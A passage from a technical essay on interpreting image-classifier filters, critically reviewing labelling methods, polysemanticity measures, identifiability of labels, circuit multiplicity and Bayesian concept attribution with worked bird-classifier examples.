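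They found this surprising and suggest that redundancy explains it. The most selective filter represents "yellow crown", "black throat" and "black cheek patch", which many other filters also represent, so the network can do without it. They also suggest that important filters represent rarer attributes.

Redundancy is a plausible explanation, but it makes single removals a poor measure of importance. Suppose a warbler's score is 3.0 above that of its nearest rival, and two similar filters each contribute 2.0 to this lead. Removing either one leaves a lead of 1.0, so the answer stays the same and both filters seem unimportant. Removing both puts the warbler's score 1.0 below its rival's. Removing groups of filters that share an attribute would reveal such redundancy, much as Bau and colleagues showed for ski resorts by removing up to 20 units together.

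A simpler possible explanation is that removing unselective filters does more damage just because they fire more often. A filter that fires on few photographs tends to have low entropy, and removing it can change only the predictions for those photographs. Comparing selective and unselective filters that fire equally often could test this.

Chance could also explain the size of the changes. If removing a filter affected about four borderline photographs, with gains and losses equally likely, the net change would have a standard deviation of 2. Among 512 filters, the most extreme results would be about ±6. Repeating the experiment on a second set of photographs would show whether the same filters cause the largest losses.

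### Labels with several terms

Filters that share a one-word label may still respond to different things. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extend Network Dissection with labels that combine attributes through AND, OR and NOT. They studied the 512 filters in the last layer of a ResNet-18 that recognises scenes, using 1,105 attributes from Broden:

1. Score every single attribute by its IoU with the filter, and keep the best ten.
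2. Combine each of these with every other attribute, using the three operators.
3. Score the new formulas and again keep the best ten.
4. Repeat up to a maximum length, and return the formula with the highest IoU.

Network Dissection labels one filter "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with three terms raises the IoU to 0.12, and one with ten terms, which describes sports fields other than football fields, raises it to 0.17. Over all filters, the average IoU rises from 0.059 with one term to 0.099 with ten.

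The labels also became much less repetitive. Mu and Andreas report the percentages below, and the other figures are calculated from the average number of occurrences per label that they report.

| Maximum number of terms | Different labels | Share of labels that occur once | Filters with a label of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 196 | 42% | about 82 of 512 |
| 3 | about 497 | 97% | about 482 of 512 |
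| 10 | 512 | 100% | 512 of 512 |

Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that filters are highly specialised, but with around ten billion possible three-term formulas, unique labels are almost guaranteed. Even two near-copies of a filter would differ slightly on some images, which could easily give them different formulas. Showing specialisation would require swapping the formulas of two filters with the same one-word label and checking that each filter's own formula fits it clearly better.

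The higher IoU is better evidence, although allowing longer formulas should never lower it if the search can also keep a shorter one. The risk of fitting noise grows quite slowly with formula length. By the bound of Yan and colleagues, the possible error with three terms is about 1.6 times that with one, and with ten terms about 2.8 times. Scoring the formulas on images not used in the search would show how much of the gain is real.

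Some of the added terms predict how the classifier behaves. One filter that contributes to "swimming hole" has the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue, the network's prediction changed to "grotto", as did those of several other networks. This is a good test because "NOT blue" looks like a term that a search might add by accident. However, they chose a handful of examples by hand, and at least one other edit, which pasted an igloo into a corridor, worked only on the network they had studied.

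Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 filters with their ten-term labels. They judged that 40 of them (31%) responded to at least some unrelated attributes. For a random sample of this size, the 95% range is about 23% to 39%. The other 88 filters fell into three groups:

- 50 had labels whose words are related, such as different kinds of tower.
- 28 had labels whose words seem unrelated, although the images have something in common. For instance, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a detector of vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.
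- 10 responded to a narrower version of an attribute, such as water that isn't blue.

The vertical-rails filter would count as polysemantic if we looked only at its attributes. A list of unrelated attributes can therefore mean that a filter responds to several things, or to one thing that is missing from the vocabulary.

### Measures of polysemantic units

Later measures compare the images that activate a unit instead of the words in its label. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, crop a unit's top images to the relevant region and convert each crop into a vector with a model such as CLIP. They then compute three scores:

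- **Clarity** is the average cosine similarity between pairs of crops.
- **Polysemanticity** comes from splitting the crops into two clusters and adding up the vectors in each. It is one minus the cosine similarity of the two sums.
- **Redundancy** is the similarity between a unit and the unit most like it, averaged over all units.

If half of a unit's crops show birds and the other half show cars, the two sums point in different directions and polysemanticity is high. In studies with more than 200 people, the scores' correlations with human judgements were above 0.74.

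Among networks trained on ImageNet, the narrow ResNet-18 had more polysemantic units, while the larger ResNet-101 had more redundant ones. The first result fits Guo and Farrell's finding that ResNet-18 had the least selective filters. The second may partly reflect the number of units, since a unit compared with 2,047 others will usually have a closer match than one compared with 511, even if the two networks learn the same mix of patterns. Dreyer and colleagues also warn that similar images don't imply similar functions. Two units might both respond to stripes, one on zebras and the other on a striped fish, and both may be necessary.

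Training also affects overlap. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made the units of a VGG-13 network clearer but more redundant. This makes sense because a network that often loses units needs backups. Dropout hardly changed two ResNets. A penalty on activations made units clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant. These experiments are more informative than comparisons between finished networks because each changes one part of the training and keeps the architecture fixed.

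Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, try to rule out groupings that arise by chance. They group the 50 image patches that most activate a filter into two to five clusters and compute three scores. The first measures how well separated the clusters are, and the second measures how well they match the images' class labels. The third measures how much better the best phrase for a cluster fits than the second best, according to CLIP. They compare each score with its values on randomised data and convert it to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is chance level. The polysemanticity index is the product of the three numbers, so chance gives about 0.125.

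In a ResNet-50, filters in the last block had higher index values than those in the block before it. The index separated real filters in the last block from randomised data with an AUROC of 0.987 according to the paper's table, but 0.599 according to its text.

The chance comparison for the first score is flawed. Gupta and Kumar randomise the patches by rotating all their vectors together, but a rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the clusters stay just as well separated. Under the procedure they describe, every filter should therefore score close to chance, which is hard to reconcile with this score's reported AUROC of 1.000.

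The third score has problems too. It does not depend on whether the clusters have different names, so two clusters that both clearly show dogs would score well. The list of phrases contains six wordings of each concept. Unless the researchers merged them, the best two phrases may be two ways to write "dog", and the gap between them would mean little.

Gupta and Kumar also took the image patch that most activated a filter, replaced it with another patch, and measured the filter's response. For ten filters with high values, a patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, and a patch from a different cluster of the same filter lowered it. They take this as causal support for the clusters. But if a filter responds to both clusters, a patch from either should activate it strongly. The drop may only mean that the new patch didn't fit its surroundings.

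The index is not very stable either. When the researchers used 40 patches instead of 50, the new ranking of filters correlated with the original at only about 0.42. When they changed the text model, the third score correlated with its earlier values at 0.21. I would therefore trust the general trends from SemanticLens more than this index's score for a particular filter.

Both measures use only top images, so they can miss associations that appear at lower activations. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a network to recognise squares, ovals and hearts in pictures where squares were usually on the left. The six pictures that most activated the "square" output all showed large squares, with no sign that position mattered. Of six pictures with scores near zero, three showed other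 shapes on the left. A bird filter's top images could likewise all show black crowns while its weaker responses depend partly on the background.

### Whether single neurons have one main job

In late 2026, several researchers argued that polysemantic neurons are much less common than the field had believed. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, draws on both image classifiers and language models. In an audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

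Evidence from image classifiers is more relevant to bird filters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early classifier, were easy to interpret. Cammarata improved its architecture, retrained it at the same size on the same data, and found that 99% to 100% of these neurons became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general, which split into particular kinds of car in larger versions.

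Cammarata also reinterprets the best-known polysemantic neuron, which fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to a news report on newsroomamerica.com (2026), the neuron responds to a V shape that both share. This resembles the vertical-rails filter of Mu and Andreas. SemanticLens would probably rate such a neuron as polysemantic, because CLIP represents cats and cars very differently. One could test the claim with pictures of a plain V shape, and with pictures of cats and cars edited to remove the V.

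Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on judgements about how many weak activations to include and what counts as a single thing. The news report also quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton objects to the broader optimism, and that objection could be right even if most neurons have one main function, because researchers would still have to explain how the neurons work together.

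*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical companion paper, supports a more moderate claim. In another Qwen model, most neurons had either a single function or one that was far more important than the rest, but some were genuinely polysemantic. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues likewise found that researchers can describe a model's computation as sparsely with neurons as with features extracted by a second network.

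The sparsity result depends on the model's size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 language models. Larger models needed more neurons for each word or word fragment, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose about twentyfold. The larger number makes a complete explanation of a decision longer, but it doesn't show that individual neurons serve several functions.

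*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, looks at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

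This approach would carry over well to the last convolutional layer of a bird classifier, where a filter's effect on the species scores is its activation multiplied by the same 200 class weights, whatever caused it to fire. A filter that responds to black crowns and black throats might serve only to raise the scores of species such as the Hooded Warbler, whose black hood covers both. To check this, one could list the species with the largest weights for each filter and use the labels in CUB-200-2011 to see which attributes they share. Guo and Farrell's filter-attribute distributions do not take these weights into account.

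The percentages should not be carried over, because Cammarata's nearly perfect result is for one retrained architecture, and Mu and Andreas judged 31% of the filters in an ordinary ResNet-18 to be polysemantic. Some of those filters may respond to a shape or texture that nobody noticed, but probably not all of them do. The result for smaller networks suggests another explanation for ResNet-18's high entropy on birds. Its filters may cover broad groups of related attributes, such as any black marking on the head. Entropy can't distinguish such a filter from one that responds to both black crowns and yellow feet, and even a filter that detects a single feature can fit several names in the vocabulary equally well.

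Even if each filter has only one function, several filters may represent the same attribute. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons before a language model gets a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to that fact. Similarly, each of the 179 "black crown" filters could have a single clear function, and the network might still recognise a black-crowned bird after losing any one of them.

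## When several labels fit the evidence equally well

A filter can have one clear function and still match several names equally well, and more photographs don't always help to choose between them. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if different values predict different data. If we only weigh two parcels together, their separate weights are not identifiable, because parcels of 2 and 3 kg give the same reading as parcels of 1 and 4 kg. Repeating the measurement gives a more precise estimate of the total but doesn't show how much each parcel weighs.

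Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply this idea to explanations of neural networks. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that whether an explanation is identifiable depends on the evidence and the permitted explanations as well as on the network. For an image classifier, the evidence may not settle which name fits a filter, which units to name, or how the units produce a decision.

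### Two names for the same images

Suppose that "yellow crown" and "yellow head" occur in exactly the same images of a probing dataset. We want to know which of the two a filter detects. For image i, let a_i be the filter's activation, and let c_i and h_i be 1 or 0 depending on whether the image has a yellow crown and a yellow head. Let g(a | 1) be the probability of activation a when the detected attribute is present, and g(a | 0) the probability when it is absent. If the images are independent, the likelihood ratio is

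P(activations | crown) / P(activations | head) = Π_i g(a_i | c_i) / g(a_i | h_i).

Since c_i = h_i for every image, every factor is 1, so their product, the likelihood ratio, is also 1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times this ratio, so the odds don't change however many images we use. If the priors were 0.7 and 0.3, the posteriors are also 0.7 and 0.3.

The argument holds for any likelihood that uses an attribute only through its list of ones and zeros, even if the images aren't independent, because the two lists are identical. For the same reason, the two names tie on IoU, correlation and every other score that compares activations with such a list. Yan and colleagues require a margin between the right label and its rivals, but here that margin is zero.

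The odds would change if we assumed that crown detectors and head detectors respond differently, for example that crown detectors fire more weakly because crowns are small. But that assumption would then determine the label, so we would need separate evidence for it.

In the formula of Guo and colleagues, "yellow crown" and "yellow head" have equal summed activations, so only TF-IDF can separate them. Their IDF is also equal, because both phrases occur in the same number of images. Any difference therefore comes from TF, which reflects how often people repeat a phrase in their captions. If "yellow crown" has 1.5 times the TF of "yellow head", it also gets 1.5 times the probability in all 2,048 filters, including any that respond to feet.

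A tie is harmless when the labels are two names for the same mark, as "red cheek patch" and "red malar strip" may be. No photograph could then separate them, so we can merge them. A yellow crown and a yellow head are different things, since a bird can have a yellow crown and a grey face. Photographs of such birds would separate the two labels. Without them, the evidence supports only "yellow crown or yellow head", and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of tied explanations in this way instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

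### Ten informative images in a thousand

Attributes in real datasets usually overlap without matching exactly. Suppose that 1,000 images divide as follows:

| | Yellow head | No yellow head |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow crown | 190 | 5 |
| No yellow crown | 5 | 800 |

The two names agree on 990 images, each of which contributes a factor of 1 to the likelihood ratio, so the ratio depends only on the other ten.

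Ten images can be enough to tell two such labels apart. As in earlier examples, suppose that a filter fires with probability 0.8 when its attribute is present and 0.1 when it's absent. It fires on four of the five birds with only a yellow crown, and on one of the five with only a yellow head. Each extra firing on the crown-only birds multiplies the odds in favour of "yellow crown" by (0.8/0.1) × (0.9/0.2) = 36. The filter fires on three more crown-only birds than head-only birds, so the odds are 36³, or about 47,000 to 1.

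These odds depend heavily on the labels being right, and the labels on the ten images are the most likely to be wrong. If 200 birds all have both a yellow crown and a yellow head, but caption writers forget to mention the head on five of them and the crown on another five, we get the same table even though no bird has one attribute without the other. The filter then fires with probability 0.8 on each of the ten birds, and any difference between the two groups of five is due to chance. Even so, the groups differ about 68% of the time, and the calculation then gives odds of at least 36 to 1 for one of the names. More captions of the same kind would tend to increase this false confidence.

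Someone should therefore look at the ten photographs before trusting such odds. That takes a few minutes, less time than checking all 1,000.

Guo and colleagues' formula has the opposite problem, because it gives the ten images too little weight. If a filter's activation is 10 on yellow crowns and 1 on everything else, its total is 1,950 for "yellow crown" and 1,905 for "yellow head". The IDF values are equal, so the right name scores 2.4% higher, and a slightly higher TF for "yellow head" would reverse the order. Yet in the ten images where only one of the names applies, the filter's mean activation is 10 for "yellow crown" and 1 for "yellow head".

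Regression methods can divide the shared evidence between the two labels, but when few images show one attribute without the other, the result depends largely on the method's assumptions. Pixel masks would help little, because the filter's map is too coarse to separate a crown from a head. The most direct remedy is to find or make more images that show one attribute without the other.

### When the photographs change

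Which attributes occur together depends on the photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues probed one scene classifier with two datasets, and Network Dissection labelled neuron 1 "counter" with ADE20k and "bottle" with Pascal. The IoUs were 0.059 and 0.049 respectively, both just above the method's minimum of 0.04. Bottles often stand on counters, so the neuron may respond to a kind of scene that contains both, but nobody seems to have tested this.

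In the appendix of their paper, Ramaswamy and colleagues count 69 neurons with very different labels, nine more than in the main text. They conclude that polysemantic neurons are not the cause. A neuron that responds to both horses and pool tables, for example, could produce such a difference because it would get whichever label was more common in the dataset. But only 7 of the 69 neurons had an IoU above 0.04 for both of their labels.

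This is good evidence against the idea that most of these neurons strongly match both labels, but weaker evidence that they respond to only one attribute. If an attribute is rare or missing in one dataset, a neuron could respond to it and still score low there. IoU also tends to be low for attributes that cover many pixels. Measuring each neuron's response to some pictures with counters but no bottles and others with bottles but no counters would test the explanation more directly.

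Descriptions of whole classes also changed with the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the classifier's output from the attributes in an image. The top attributes for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice-rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

Linear classifiers also recognised 32 attributes well from the network's activations when trained separately on ADE20k and Pascal, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88. But the two directions learned for the same attribute had almost nothing in common, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. This is possible because a layer with hundreds of units has many directions that separate the same two groups of images. Recognising an attribute well with one direction therefore doesn't show that it is the only direction for that attribute.

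To get a single answer, we have to specify which population of images the label describes. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images like the training data. To measure how similar a probing dataset is to the training data, they keep the classifier's features, reset its final layer, and train that layer on the probing images to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained layer matched 63.7% of the scene predictions with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k.

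For a bird classifier probed with CUB-200-2011, the figure was 89.3%. Part of the difference may come from the number of classes, 200 species against 365 scenes, but the difference still supports using the bird collection to name bird filters. Using that collection doesn't separate attributes that occur together in it. If every yellow-crowned bird in the collection also has a yellow head, the label describes the filter's behaviour on those birds, and the filter could behave differently on a bird with only one of these attributes.

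### The same classifier with different units

So far, the filter has been fixed and only its label has been uncertain. But a classifier's last layer can also be written in terms of different units without changing any of its decisions.

In the warbler example, filter 1 has an activation of 2.0 and a class weight of 1.5, and filter 2 has an activation of 0.5 and a weight of −1.0. Together they contribute 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 to the warbler's score. Now define two new units:

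G_1 = F_1 + F_2 and G_2 = F_1 + 3F_2.

The change loses no information, because we can recover the filters as F_1 = (3G_1 − G_2)/2 and F_2 = (G_2 − G_1)/2. Substituting these into the score gives new weights of 2.75 and −1.25. On the warbler photograph, the new units have values of 2.5 and 3.5, so they contribute 6.875 − 4.375 = 2.5, the same as before. This works for every photograph, and for every species if we change its weights in the same way. In general, if an invertible matrix A turns the activations F into AF, multiplying the class weights by the inverse of A leaves all scores unchanged.

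The attribute distributions do change. If both filters have the same total score over all attributes, the sum version of Guo and colleagues' formula gives each new unit a weighted average of the old distributions:

| | Yellow crown | Short beak | Black throat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Filter 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| G_1 = filter 1 + filter 2 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| G_2 = filter 1 + 3 × filter 2 | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.625 |

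The original layer has a unit for yellow crowns and a unit for black throats, but both new units have "black throat" as their top attribute. If we leave out units with negative contributions, the main reason for the warbler decision also changes, from "yellow crown" with the original filters to "black throat" with the new units. The two classifiers produce the same scores for every picture, so comparing their decisions could not show which description is right.

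The total class score on the images that show a given attribute doesn't depend on the choice of units, so both sets must give the same total. Each image's class score is a weighted sum of its activations, plus a constant. Apart from that constant, the total therefore comes from multiplying each unit's summed activations on those images by its class weight and adding the results over all units. The total shows which attributes accompany a high warbler score, but it doesn't connect any of them with a filter.

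### The case for naming filters

One argument for preferring the original filters is that the network applies its nonlinearity, the ReLU, to each filter separately. A network that mixed its filters before the ReLU would compute something different. For example, suppose two filters have values of 3 and −2. If the ReLU comes first, they become 3 and 0, which add up to 3. If we add them first, we get 1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged.

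Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, show that a linear change before a ReLU can be undone by a linear change after it only if it does nothing more than reorder the filters and multiply each by a positive number. Neither affects filter names much, since reordering only changes a filter's position in the list and rescaling leaves its summed distribution the same. To check the theory, they changed one layer of a small classifier, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers. Random rotations reduced accuracy much more than reordering and rescaling did.

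They then repeated the rotation experiment Bau and colleagues had done on AlexNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation again reduced the number of units that Network Dissection could label. In a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, rotation made no difference, and in a ConvNeXt, which has no nonlinearity there either, the number went up. The two networks without this nonlinearity also had far fewer labelled attributes before rotation. This suggests the ReLU is a large part of why nameable patterns end up on single filters.

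*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports the same conclusion with different evidence. When the usual activation functions were replaced with ones that single out different directions, the activations clustered around those directions instead of around individual neurons.

This is a reasonable case for naming the filters of a network such as ResNet-50, but it doesn't show that the classifier's decisions depend on those filters in any special way. The change of units in the warbler example happens after the last ReLU. Only averaging and a weighted sum follow, and neither treats the original filters differently from any other invertible mix of them. The reasons to prefer the original filters are that the network actually computes them and that training tends to put nameable patterns there.

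Requiring activations to be non-negative doesn't single out the original filters either. It would rule out a unit such as F_1 − F_2, which can be negative, but not G_1 or G_2, which never are. A stronger rule would be to choose the units that are inactive most often. Real filters are rarely this selective, but if filter 1 were zero on every bird without a yellow crown and filter 2 were zero on every bird without a black throat, then G_1 and G_2 would be zero only on birds with neither, so the rule would select the original filters.

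Another network trained on the same photographs may have different filters. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another. When the connection could mix filters freely, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder and rescale them, accuracy fell by up to about 10% for most layers. The second network's filters are therefore not just reordered and rescaled copies of the first's. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) similarly concludes that the choice of units matters within a network, but that networks can reach the same accuracy with different sets of units. A list of filter names therefore describes one trained classifier and shouldn't be treated as a list of the features needed to recognise birds.

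### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Even if the filters are the right units and we know what each one responds to, there can be several accounts of how they produce a decision. Méloux and colleagues studied this in networks small enough that they could list every candidate account.

The main example is a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. There are several ways to compute XOR, with different intermediate steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", then accept either.

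Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways. The first starts from the network:

1. List every circuit, meaning every subset of the neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output.
2. Run each circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and keep those that compute XOR perfectly.
3. For each of these, list every consistent way to interpret its neurons as logical operations such as AND and OR.

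There were 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

The second way starts from an algorithm and looks for groups of neurons that could carry out its intermediate steps. The test, called an interchange intervention, runs the network on two inputs and copies the group's values from one run into the other. If the group carries out the step, the network's output should match the algorithm's output after the same swap. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, and together they could be placed in the network in 159 ways.

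Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach, and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations, probably because the network then had less spare capacity. A bird classifier has to separate 200 species, which may also reduce the number, but it has thousands of filters.

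The totals exaggerate how much the explanations differ, because two circuits count as different even if they share all but one connection. Many of the 45,543 are presumably nearly identical. A circuit that works on its own also may not be what the full network uses. The more troubling result is that two different algorithms both passed the interchange test, which neither of these objections explains.

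### Replies to the XOR result

One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, noting that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control what a network does. This works as long as the rival explanations lead to the same predictions in the cases that matter. For example, one explanation might be that a classifier uses yellow crowns, and another that it uses yellow heads. Either will do for birds that have both, but they lead to different predictions for a bird with a yellow crown and a grey face.

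Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation. In the XOR experiments, this ruled out some explanations but still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also ask why we should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a case where simplicity can't help even in principle, because the two simplest explanations are mirror images of each other.

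Third, the problem may occur only in tiny networks. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for it in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered questions that need two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons, replaced their values with those from the first step alone, and checked whether the model now preferred the intermediate answer. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

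Replacing all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. These 17 included 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between less and more confident cases after seeing some of the results, so the effect of confidence needs a new test. The finding that separate subsets can each change the answer doesn't depend on the cutoff.

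Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how different but defensible analysis choices affect the resulting explanation. He ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small, an older language model, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit for the same task. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections. The behaviour was mainly in the early layers in about 48% of the circuits and mainly in the late layers in 44%.

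Some of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, since a circuit of 10 connections can share at most 5% with one of 200. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, two analyses still disagreed about the layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. So the methods find something real, but not reliably enough for a single analysis to establish where the behaviour is. The study covers only one model and one task, and its different settings measure slightly different things.

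### Better interventions and their limits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why explanations may not be unique. One is underspecification, where many descriptions fit the same observations, as with the different directions that Ramaswamy and colleagues found for one attribute. The remedy is to permit fewer kinds of explanation. The other is overdetermination, where the network has several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. The remedy is then to test the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

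Suppose a classifier recognises a species if either of two black-crown filters, A and B, is active, and both are active on every bird of that species. If we test explanations by keeping some filters and removing the rest, "it uses filter A" and "it uses filter B" both pass. They are also equally simple, since each involves one filter. But if we switch off only A, the classifier still recognises the bird, which rules out the explanation that it relies only on A. Switching off only B rules out the other, leaving the explanation that either filter is enough.

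This works because we can control each filter separately and have only a few explanations to compare. Interchange tests often search all possible mixtures of units for a matching direction, which can make them too easy to pass. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm matches any network perfectly if the mapping between them can be an arbitrary nonlinear function. In experiments, such mappings gave nearly perfect scores even for networks with random weights. The paper suggests allowing only linear mappings when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant features linearly.

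That restriction isn't enough by itself. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear mapping can combine a direction that only detects something with a different direction that controls the output. They found such false matches in language models tested on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

In the warbler example, filter 3 has a class weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the warbler's score. Suppose it detects black throats, with an activation of 0 on one photograph and 2 on another, and filter 1 has an activation of 2 on both. If we treat the sum of filters 1 and 3 as a single unit, its value is 2 on the first photograph and 4 on the second. To copy the second value into the first photograph without changing anything else, an interchange test raises both filters by 1. Filter 1 has a weight of 1.5, so the warbler's score rises by 1.5.

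The classifier ignores filter 3, but a black throat still appears to make it more confident in the warbler. Swapping each filter separately shows that this appearance is wrong, because filter 1 has the same value on both photographs and changing filter 3 doesn't affect the score.

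## Separating attributes that occur together

If two attributes always occur together in a set of photographs, those photographs can't show which one a filter responds to. To separate the attributes, some methods add an assumption about how to divide credit for the filter's response between them. Others find or make images that show one attribute without the other.

### Bayesian regression on attribute scores

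Regression finds weights that let all the attributes jointly predict a class score, rather than measuring how well each one predicts it alone. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Bayesian version called U-ACE. It takes a trained network, a set of unlabelled images and a list of phrases. For each class, it returns a weight for every phrase and a measure of that weight's uncertainty.

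The model for one class is

S(x) ≈ v_1 m_1(x) + v_2 m_2(x) + … + v_K m_K(x),

where S(x) is the class score of image x, m_k(x) measures how strongly the image shows attribute k, and v_k is the attribute's weight. U-ACE gets the attribute values from CLIP and corrects them for how well the network represents each attribute:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the phrase, and call it cos θ_k.
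2. Find the direction in the network's last layer whose values best match CLIP's scores for the phrase over all images. Call the cosine similarity of this match cos α_k.
3. Set m_k(x) = cos θ_k × cos α_k, with an error of s_k(x) = sin θ_k × sin α_k.

Suppose CLIP gives an image and a phrase a similarity of 0.3. If the network's layer matches CLIP's scores closely (cos α = 0.95), the attribute value is 0.285 with an error of 0.30. If the match is poor (cos α = 0.5), the value is 0.15 with an error of 0.83.

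These errors set the prior. Each weight has a normal prior with a mean of zero and a variance of λ/ε_k², where ε_k is the attribute's average error over the images and λ is a constant. In the example, the poorly matched attribute has a prior 2.8 times as narrow, so it takes stronger evidence to move its weight away from zero. The posterior is also normal, with mean μ and covariance Σ:

Σ⁻¹ = β M Mᵀ + D/λ and μ = β Σ M S.

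M is the table of attribute values, with a row per attribute and a column per image. S lists the class scores, D has the squared average errors on its diagonal, and β sets how closely the model must fit the scores. The first term of Σ⁻¹ grows with the number of images while the second stays fixed, so the prior usually matters less when there are more images. Piratla and colleagues choose λ and β by maximum likelihood and rank each attribute by its weight divided by the weight's standard deviation.

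The prior prevents a common failure of ordinary regression. In one test, a small network separated red and green images from blue and white ones, and the only phrases available were "red or blue", "blue or red", "green or blue" and "blue or green". Each phrase fits images from both classes, so their weights should all be near zero. An older regression method gave the first two phrases weights of −75.4 and 21.9, although they mean the same thing, while U-ACE gave them 0.1 and 0.

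Two nearly identical attributes can receive large opposing weights because the difference between them happens to fit the scores. Suppose one attribute's values are 2% useful signal, another's are 1%, and the rest of both is the same irrelevant pattern. Weights of 99 and −98 cancel the pattern and recover the signal exactly. A prior centred on zero makes such weights very improbable.

On real images, Piratla and colleagues used U-ACE and other methods to explain a scene classifier with 730 attributes. They compared each method's ranking of the attributes with that of a regression on human labels, using ranks scaled from 0 to 1. For the 20 attributes that mattered most in the regression, U-ACE's ranks differed from the regression's by an average of 0.09 with ADE20k images and 0.11 with Pascal images, compared with 0.13 and 0.18 for the best of the other methods. Switching between the two datasets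 changed U-ACE's ranks by 0.19 and the other methods' ranks by 0.32 to 0.41. However, it also changed the regression's ranks by 0.41, so the regression is an unreliable standard.

A better test used 40 ImageNet classes with a known incidental feature, such as doors in pictures of doormats. Choosing from a list of 2,020 words, U-ACE placed the feature in its top ten for 25 classes and in its top 50 for 36. The two older regression methods placed it in their top ten for 14 and 22 classes. Piratla and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only whether the known feature appeared, not how many of the other words were wrong.

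### How the prior divides shared credit

Keeping weights small, as U-ACE does, doesn't reveal which of two co-occurring attributes the network uses. If CLIP gives "yellow crown" and "yellow head" identical scores on every image, the evidence depends only on the sum of their weights. Their errors are identical too, so they have the same prior, and the posterior gives each half of the total whether the network used crowns, heads or both.

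The full posterior shows the problem, but a ranked list of attributes does not. However many images we add, the variance of the difference between the two weights stays at its prior value, and each weight's standard deviation can fall only to 71% of its prior value. A reader could tell from the covariance of the two weights that the data had determined only their sum.

In practice, CLIP scores the two phrases slightly differently on the same photographs, and U-ACE uses these differences. They may reflect what the photographs show, for example if crowns are brighter in some and heads in others. They may also reflect how often each phrase appeared in CLIP's training data.

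### Dividing a layer's variance

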